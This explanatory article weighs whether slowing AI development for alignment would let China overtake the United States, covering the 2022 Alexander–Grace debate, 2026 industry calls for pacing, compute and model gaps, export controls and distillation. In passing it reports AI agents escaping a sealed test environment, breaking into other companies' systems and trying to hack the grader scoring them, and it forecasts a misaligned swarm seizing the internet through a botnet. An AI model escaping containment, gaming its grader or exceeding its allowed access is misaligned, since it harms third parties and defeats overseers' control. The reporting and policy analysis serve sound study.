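# Slowing AI for alignment work: would China get there first, and would sharing alignment solutions change the outcome?

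## What is the argument that slowing down lets a rival win?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to slow down. Those who favour it think that AI systems are gaining power faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that extra time would let safety research catch up. A recurring objection is that a rival country, almost always named as China, would keep going, reach the most powerful systems first and decide what happens with them.

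Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is watching it. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, rather than safer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions. Under pacing, development continues, but capabilities advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A country's lead is how far ahead it is, usually measured in months of progress.

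Laid out in steps, the objection runs:

1. One side, the United States alone or with its allies, slows its AI development.
2. The other side, China, does not.
3. China therefore builds the most powerful systems first.
4. That outcome is worse than the risk that the delay removes.

The third step does not follow from the first two alone. If China's pace doesn't change, China gets there first only if the delay is longer than the American lead. For example, if American developers are ten months ahead and a slowdown delays them by four months, they are still six months ahead.

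Whether China would carry on regardless depends on whether Chinese regulators already restrain developers and whether Western pressure could push those regulators to do more. It also depends on verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement instead of trusting it to.

The last step is to compare the two risks, and people often mention only one. Suppose a slowdown cuts the chance that humans lose control of AI, whoever builds it, from 20% to 15%, but raises the chance that China gets there first from 10% to 30%. The slowdown is then worth it only if a Chinese win would be less than a quarter as bad as a loss of control. The argument therefore depends on how bad a Chinese win would be and how much safety developers give up when they race. The result could also change if American researchers found alignment methods that worked and gave them to Chinese developers.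 That would make a Chinese win less likely to end in a loss of control, though the political objections to a Chinese win would remain.

China is the only country whose companies compete closely with the American leaders. In principle the rival could be any technically capable country, and people in the early debate also mentioned Russia and Iran. 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha, relays the American worry that Chinese start-ups have been catching up faster with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. (The headline is a complaint that Americans bring up China whether or not they want to slow down.) The focus on China is also political, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that authoritarian states might build stronger models than American companies do (quoted in Willison, 2026).

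### Alexander and Grace, 2022

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is widely read by people who worry about AI, raised the objection in his post "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" on 8 August 2022 (recorded by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He began with the case for slowing. He compared AI to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, since two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capabilities companies. Yet many safety researchers believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay it until somebody did. Perhaps they should act more like environmentalists and press for rules that would hamstring the industry, as European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had more or less done to theirs.

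People mainly remember his doubts about this plan. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, summarized three of them that December in her reply, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). First, safety campaigners would mostly slow the United States, leaving people elsewhere to determine whether the world survived and whose values shaped it. Criticism would likewise discourage careful companies but not reckless ones. Second, a worldwide agreement would avoid this problem, but some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. Third, safety researchers would lose the goodwill of their friends in capabilities research, who are useful to them.

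Alexander described a choice between OpenAI reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040, Facebook reaching it in 2044 and China reaching it in 2048. The dates were only illustrative, but the example suggests he was thinking of a series of developers, each less welcome than the last, more than a contest between two countries. He also did not rule out a deal with Beijing. When he told policy specialists how hard a deal would be, they asked him whether it was harder than aligning AI.

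Grace thought people had dismissed the idea of slowing AI too quickly. She had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, though her first guess was "probably". She objected to a double standard among people who readily set out to design a safe version of a machine that could take over the world, yet regarded coordination among companies and governments as a fantasy. She defined slowing broadly, to include reducing funding for AI in general, moving people from risky projects to other ones, or halting one category of work until researchers could be confident it was safe.

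Much of her essay lists technologies that people chose to hold back. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own experiments. Neglect can also delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace's list also contains an early hint that China might restrain itself. Genetically modifying humans could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

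These cases are evidence against the idea that every profitable technology is developed without delay. They are weaker evidence against the China objection, because a country that delayed a vaccine trial gave its rivals no military advantage. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Grace could cite non-proliferation, but the leading powers agreed to it only after they had built the bomb.

Grace also argued from incentives. People tend to picture the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. That picture fits only if winning is worth something. If the finished system would probably escape its makers, the winner gets nothing, and self-interest is reason enough to stay out of the race. Grace compared this to not eating sand, on which the whole world coordinates very well because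 hardly anyone would gain by eating it. An excerpt from *Let's think about slowing down AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds her suspicion that the idea of a "race" sticks in people's minds more readily than the alternatives. She recognized the argument's weakness, which is that a government may misjudge the danger, or may understand it and still think its chances are good.

She also thought that slowing a dangerous technology is good on almost any view of the world, while speeding up an arms race between superpowers is good on one particular view and terrible if that view is wrong. One reader replied that people close to the US government would say the reverse, that being ahead of China is plainly good and the danger from AI is speculative. The two camps of 2026 disagree in much the same way.

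Alexander later qualified his own objection. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argued that some of those who want to win the race are inconsistent, because they dismiss alignment as science fiction but insist that a short delay would be fatal. If AI is an ordinary technology like electricity or the car, a country that comes second can steal it and catch up, so it loses little. If AI is so powerful that coming first is decisive, alignment matters more than ever. In another post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he judged the effect of safety concerns on the race to be "so small that even the sign is uncertain", though a halt of a year or more would have a larger effect.

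The idea of giving China an alignment solution came up in the same discussions. A reader of the 2022 post thought that if safety work slowed America down and China got there first, Americans would still wish they had a solution they could hand to China and beg it to use. Alexander expressed a similar view in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, where he preferred that everyone cooperate on implementing an alignment solution and ranked a win for "the good guys" second.

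### The companies take up the question, 2026

For years this was an argument among people with little say over the pace of AI. In 2026 the companies joined in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the change through three disclosures:

- On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had taught itself to exploit security flaws that had sat unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.
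- On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.
- On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had got out of a sealed test environment and onto the internet, where they broke into the systems of at least two other companies.

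A week after the last of these, employees of the AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms. By 2 August, Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence.

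The signatories made a modest request: they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued for starting early because pacing will take cooperation between companies and eventually between governments. If nobody prepares, he wrote, they will either fail to coordinate or do it by much worse means.

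In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, this time without conditions, that developers must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. Second, he pointed to the OpenAI break-out, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that was scoring its performance. The damage was slight, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. This is one well-placed person's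 forecast, and other developers may put the date elsewhere, but he added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
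2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei wrote that the pause campaigners called for in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" by comparison and argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Grace's 2022 list of reasons people gave her for not slowing down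 included a similar argument, that if safety work is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, the best plan may be to get close to them and then stop. The difficulty is that a slowdown helps research most just when a rival has the most to gain by not joining in.

Amodei's condition, as Guancha reported from the essay, was that any global slowdown should in the near term preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He warned that if America sharply limited itself in the belief that China would do the same, and China did not, China could gain a geopolitical advantage, so an agreement would need strict verification. He also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips, on the theft of model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work) and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He accepts most of the objection, agreeing that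 China might not slow and that a Chinese lead would be bad. But he denies that slowing has to put China ahead, since he would slow only as far as the lead allows. The condition also suits his company, which competes with Chinese developers. That doesn't make the condition wrong, but it does explain some of the suspicion it met. On CBS on 13 September he was less sure about a global slowdown. He said the military advantage of being first was so great that he did not know whether a shared speed limit was possible, but that countries should try.

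Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed support for some slowing or oversight. President Donald Trump did not, and on the day of the CBS interview he came out against slowing AI. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that whoever wins AI wins, and that he wanted the country to stay ahead. Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, but he thinks its lead leaves some room to slow down, while Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep up speed.

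David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead on AI and cryptocurrency, said OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down by themselves if they really believed their models were dangerous, and that giving up some performance for reliability and predictability was good business anyway. He has a point if customers will pay for reliability, because a careful company then loses less by slowing than talk of a race implies. But a company that slows alone still risks losing ground to American competitors long before Chinese ones become a factor. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, and it is also why Amodei's second step covers the whole industry.

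## How far behind is China, and what keeps it there?

Amodei would slow American developers only as far as their lead allows. Estimates of that lead published in 2026 run from almost nothing to a year, partly because people measure different things. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in November 2025, Alexander split the race into three levels: compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run models), the models themselves, and applications (what factories, offices and armies do with the models). He thought America was far ahead in compute, ahead in models because of its compute, and likely to fall behind in applications.

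According to Alexander, China knows it is behind and has a strategy that some observers call "fast follow", which means staying close to the leader by adopting its discoveries. China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then it plans to smuggle chips and copy American advances, so that its models are one or two years behind rather than four or five. It also plans to put those models into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than America does. Alexander based this account mostly on personal conversations, so it is informed opinion rather than a reading of documents. He added that the plan makes sense only to people who don't expect superintelligence, because a head start in drones won't count for much if American models become superintelligent while Chinese ones are still a year away.

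### Compute

The American advantage is largest and easiest to measure in compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes running estimates on its page *Geopolitics of AI*. In October 2026, it estimated from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States. That is roughly seven times China's share of about 10%, which includes the chips China makes itself.

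The gap is bigger when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, smaller than that of any one of the top American cloud companies, and shrinking. But this estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a common yardstick for AI chips) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

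Chinese factories can't make up the difference soon. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports export controls, attributes the shortfall to China's lack of chipmaking tools that the United States and its allies refuse to sell. It cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips came out usable, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's newest. In every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip, the processor came from a stockpile that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made before the United States tightened its rules.

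### Models

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Using data from 2023 through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model on the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found the open models four months behind on average. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is roughly China's gap too.

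The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and many people concluded that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, in tests by the evaluator Arena, the model had beaten the best from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 went through 35 benchmark results that Moonshot itself had published. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Kimi K3 third, behind those two models.

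Fable 5 scored 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 scored 158, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the five-point gap is equivalent to roughly four months.

Kimi K3 compared less well with American models in hacking tests a week after the launch. CAISI (2026) ran the tests jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), with the American models' safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models finished it six and seven times. Another test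 gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The leading American models built attacks that could run arbitrary code for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

It still beat every earlier open-weight model at hacking, and the gap had been shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models released in 2026 were four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

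Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3% and called it the lowest on record. These percentages are hard to interpret because two models that both answer nearly every question on a test get similar scores, even if one is a year older.

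On the evidence from 2026, publicly available Chinese models are about four to eight months behind in general ability and further behind on the hardest hacking tasks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a hawkish Washington think tank, put the gap at three to twelve months in a report that circulated in China in translation as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

### The economy and the armed forces

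Nobody has measured how many months separate the two countries at the third level, and the available figures are mixed. According to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's index, the United States was far ahead in private AI investment, at $285.9 billion, while China was ahead in robots and in highly rated research papers. Epoch found in October that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But low revenue doesn't necessarily mean low use. CNAS found that Chinese models were selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and were spreading into manufacturing, energy and carmaking. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argued that uses like these were turning a technological race into a test of each country's economic model.

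The military evidence is thinner. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, warned that the Chinese armed forces were already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, and could field a new capability in weeks. CNAS was more cautious, judging Chinese models good enough for intelligence analysis and planning operations but thinking that their energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. SCSP found documented state use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect ties for Moonshot and another developer, MiniMax.

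Alexander's prediction that China will win at this level is plausible, mainly because China is strong in robots and manufacturing, but nobody has shown that the prediction has come true.

### Why a large lead in chips buys only a few months

Alexander thought a tenfold advantage in compute gave a lead of one to two years. Chinese models are not as far behind as they should be by that rule.

Part of the answer is that a country's best model uses only some of the country's total compute. Josh You (2026) pointed out in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. A Chinese company that gets a large share of its country's supply can therefore be closer to OpenAI in compute than the national ratio suggests. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train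 their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Epoch's ratios by country and by owner would both miss these rented chips.

This can't be the whole answer, because individual training runs also differ greatly in compute. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about sixteen times as much compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Google's best model from March 2025. Moonshot was therefore some seven months behind with perhaps a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, so Alexander's rule looks too pessimistic for a company that is following others.

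Following takes less compute than leading, because much research fails and a follower that reads the published results can skip many of the failures. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, rather than for training its public models or serving customers. Alexander himself thought that most advances in either country soon reach the other, through publication or theft. But besides copying, China also trains its own researchers. TIME cited a Stanford analysis that found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1, the model that first alarmed Washington in January 2025, had never left China to study or work.

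#### Distillation

American companies put more weight on distillation. Developers legitimately distil their own models all the time. The complaint is that Chinese companies do it to American models in secret, through fake accounts and through relays that hide where a request comes from. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies:

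| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and SCSP, which compiled them, warned that nobody had independently verified the counts. The US government has still taken them seriously. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a memorandum on distillation attacks, and by May 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against such attacks. After Kimi K3 appeared, OSTP director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic.

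It is harder to say how much distillation helps. SCSP conceded that benchmark scores can't distinguish ability that Chinese labs engineered themselves from ability they copied. In *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder took Kimi K3's uneven results as support for the distillation accusation. Distillation could explain the model's weaker hacking results if American models refuse most hacking requests, leaving few good answers to copy, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

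The best evidence that distillation helps Chinese developers is what happened when American companies made it harder. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. The article relies on that one anonymous source for the explanation, and Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three or four times its size. Still, if distillation had been of little use, blocking it would not have delayed Z.AI much.

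#### What the comparisons leave out

The real gap may also be larger than the measured one. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish and can train with them in mind, and Kimi K3 did better on Moonshot's own selection than in the government tests. AISI found a somewhat longer lag on long, many-step attacks than on short tasks. If long tasks matter most for AI research or war, a general index understates the American lead.

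Public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and it quoted a Chinese security analyst who said that the Americans had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening its swords. The time between finishing a model and releasing it is part of the lead, but outsiders can't measure it. Chinese companies have also begun to withhold their best models, which offsets some of the American lead that public comparisons miss.

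### What export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. To see how much depends on those rules, the Institute for Progress projected how much new AI compute each country would obtain in 2026 under different policies:

| Assumption | Ratio of new compute, US to China |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| No exports, but smugglers divert 4% of American chips | about 11 to 1 |
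| Nvidia sells China a cut-down version of its latest chip, the B30A, at its pre-2022 share of sales | 4 to 1 |
| The broader sales that Alexander took from the same report | about 2 to 1 |
| All American chip companies sell as much as they can | China slightly ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

Alexander rounded the second line down to ten. The figure falls steeply from the first line to the second because China makes so few chips. In the projection, American companies produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Chinese companies produce 167,000. If American buyers take three-quarters of the American output, they get about 5.2 million, or 31 times the Chinese figure. Just 4% of American production is 276,000 chips, which would more than double China's supply if they went there. Enforcement against smugglers therefore matters a great deal, and Alexander noted that the bureau responsible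 had about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

These ratios cover only chips added in one year. The total stock is more evenly split, which is why Epoch's ratio is closer to seven to one. The one-year ratios are also projections from October 2025. The policy debate soon shifted to the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and in January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to manage how many H200s Chinese customers could buy. The Carnegie Endowment thought the number mattered most, since a few hundred thousand chips would be very different from several million. For that debate, the Institute for Progress recalculated the case with no exports or smuggling and got a ratio of between 21 and 49 to 1, depending on the arithmetic precision the chips use, so the 31 to 1 ratio is only a rough estimate.

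#### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November, Chinese companies could legally use chips they were barred from buying by logging in to data centres in countries such as Malaysia, because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced a rule to close this loophole.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports or passes on the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of chip power. By Nvidia's specifications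 that is only about 750 H100s, whereas developers train the biggest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule adds up data centres that share their computing, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now also generally requires a licence because of the risk of smuggling, though many American companies are exempt.

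Moonshot expects the rule to hurt it. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 might be delayed until 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays at DeepSeek too, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* was also pessimistic.

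Moonshot could release models less often without falling further behind the American frontier at each release. Its newest model would then be three months older on average than it is now. But if Moonshot needed a year to make the progress it used to make in six months, it would fall another six months behind every year. The sources don't make clear which they expect. By early December the rule was two weeks old, too recent for any published test to have measured its effect.

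### Anthropic's two scenarios, and the case against controls

Anthropic had asked for a rule like this in May. In its first scenario for 2028, the US government stops smuggling, blocks China's access to foreign data centres and punishes distillation. American models end up 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is still growing. In the second scenario, the government takes none of these steps or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the remaining gap by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, adequate systems abroad.

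Anthropic is an interested party and the main accuser on distillation. The 12-to-24-month lead is its picture of what good policy might achieve, and the paper includes no calculation to support it. The figure isn't absurd, because it is close to what Alexander thought a tenfold compute advantage should provide, and chips and copying are the two things Chinese developers themselves now complain about losing. If AI systems do more of the research, whoever has more chips to run them on should also find better methods sooner.

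The usual objection to export controls is that they help China become self-sufficient in chips, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which uses the income to develop better chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argued for limited sales so that American companies could compete with Huawei in its home market. Alexander described and rejected a subtler version of the objection, in which self-sufficiency in chips is perhaps China's fifth national priority but would become its first if the American lead grew too large.

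The Institute for Progress replied that Huawei can't make enough chips even for China, so American sales would add to Chinese compute and displace very few Huawei chips. It also replied that the Chinese government supports Huawei whatever the US government does. In 2025, Chinese regulators barred companies from buying some of the weaker Nvidia chips that US export controls still allowed. China's big state chipmaking programmes also began years before the controls.

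The replies seem stronger than the objection over the next few years. After four years of controls, Huawei's output is still under 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch expects that share to fall if the memory controls hold. The objection is stronger over a longer period. Alexander expected China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s, and if an American slowdown lasted that long, the US could no longer count on its advantage in compute.

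## How much delay would use up the lead?

Three numbers decide how far a slowdown eats into a lead. L is the lead in months. D is the delay, meaning the months of progress the leader gives up. Finally, s is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's own advances, whether through distillation or through copying published methods. If the leader stood still for D months, a fully independent follower would gain D months on it. A follower that borrows loses the borrowed part and gains only D × (1 − s). So:

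lead left = L − D × (1 − s)

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months. Suppose the lead is eight months and the United States delays for three. If half of China's progress depends on American advances (s = 0.5), China gains a month and a half, and the United States keeps a lead of 6.5 months. If none of it does (s = 0), the United States keeps five months. A one-year delay would leave the United States two months ahead in the first case and four months behind in the second. These figures are only illustrative, and s is the one people know least about.

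The formula also favors the leader. A follower eight months behind still has eight months of existing American work to copy, so an American slowdown might barely slow it at first. In the worst case, China would continue at full speed for eight months, until it drew level, and slow down only when it had nothing new to copy. A delay much shorter than the lead is therefore safe on either view, but for longer delays a high s protects the lead less than the formula suggests.

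The lead also belongs to the United States as a whole, so one American developer slowing down alone would shrink it only if no other American developer were as far along.

### How much China borrows

*America First*, a Substack post written soon after Kimi K3's release, asks for roughly this number, the proportion of any non-American developer's release that is "downstream" of the public abilities of American models. The post acknowledges that the evidence so far is mostly "a few interesting tweets", including a rough breakdown of Kimi K3 by the independent researcher Gavin Leech.

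Researchers could estimate s better by training two copies of an open-weight model, one with outputs from American models in its training data and one without, and comparing them. This would measure the effect of distillation but not of copied ideas. They could also check whether Chinese progress slows when American companies go a long time between releases, or after those companies block distillation, as they seem to have done to Z.AI.

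Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The speedup is smaller than 3.5 because researchers can't split all their work into experiments that run side by side. A Chinese lab relying on itself would then move at about 53% of the American speed and fall further behind every month, but the gap has held steady or shrunk since 2023. If borrowing makes up the other 47%, this gives another rough estimate of s, close to a half. But Chinese labs may use their compute better, which would make s lower, and the 1.9 is a guess.

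### What safety rules cost

The cheapest kind of slowdown is testing and paperwork. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimated the cost of complying with the bills under discussion in late 2025, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These required the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests on budgets that he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which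 campaigners were likely to ask for next.

With 2% less compute, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger. Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead, losing 2% shortens the lead by three to six days.

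He also gave reasons why safety rules might lengthen the lead. Data centres designed to contain an AI are also hard for Chinese spies to break into. Chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. By preventing an accident, a modest rule might also prevent a panicked overreaction like the one he thought aviation suffered after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The blogger Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of this but not the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he objected that the 1% to 2% covers only the direct costs. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thought it slowed the business by far more than that. Rules create what he called "coordination friction", as people wait for approvals and try fewer things. Rules may also put off the young researchers the labs most want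 to hire, and they tend to accumulate, as financial rules did after 2008.

He is right that nobody has measured the friction, though it would have to be very large to use up the lead. If the true cost were ten times Alexander's figure, or 20% of training costs, the United States would lose one to two months by the same rule of thumb. Alexander himself considered a worse case, in which ten rules each cost 10%. Training would then cost twice as much, and the United States would lose about four to seven months, which is most of the present lead.

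Krishnan's other objection was that Alexander relied on China's leaders continuing to doubt superintelligence. The Chinese government is good at redirecting money when it sees an opportunity, and DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, already believes in superintelligence. To show how much depends on such assumptions, Krishnan took five uncertain factors, such as the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment, gave each four levels, and asked Claude to simulate the resulting 1,024 worlds. He didn't claim the results were accurate. He argued that people should debate particular safety rules, because such rules look harmless in some of these worlds and harmful in others.

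The one agreement that the US government and the industry have signed would use up little of the lead, because the companies committed to supervision, not to slowing down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. According to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), the companies promised internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by their boards. The promises have no legal force, but *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

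### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that American law require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company. He also wanted a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

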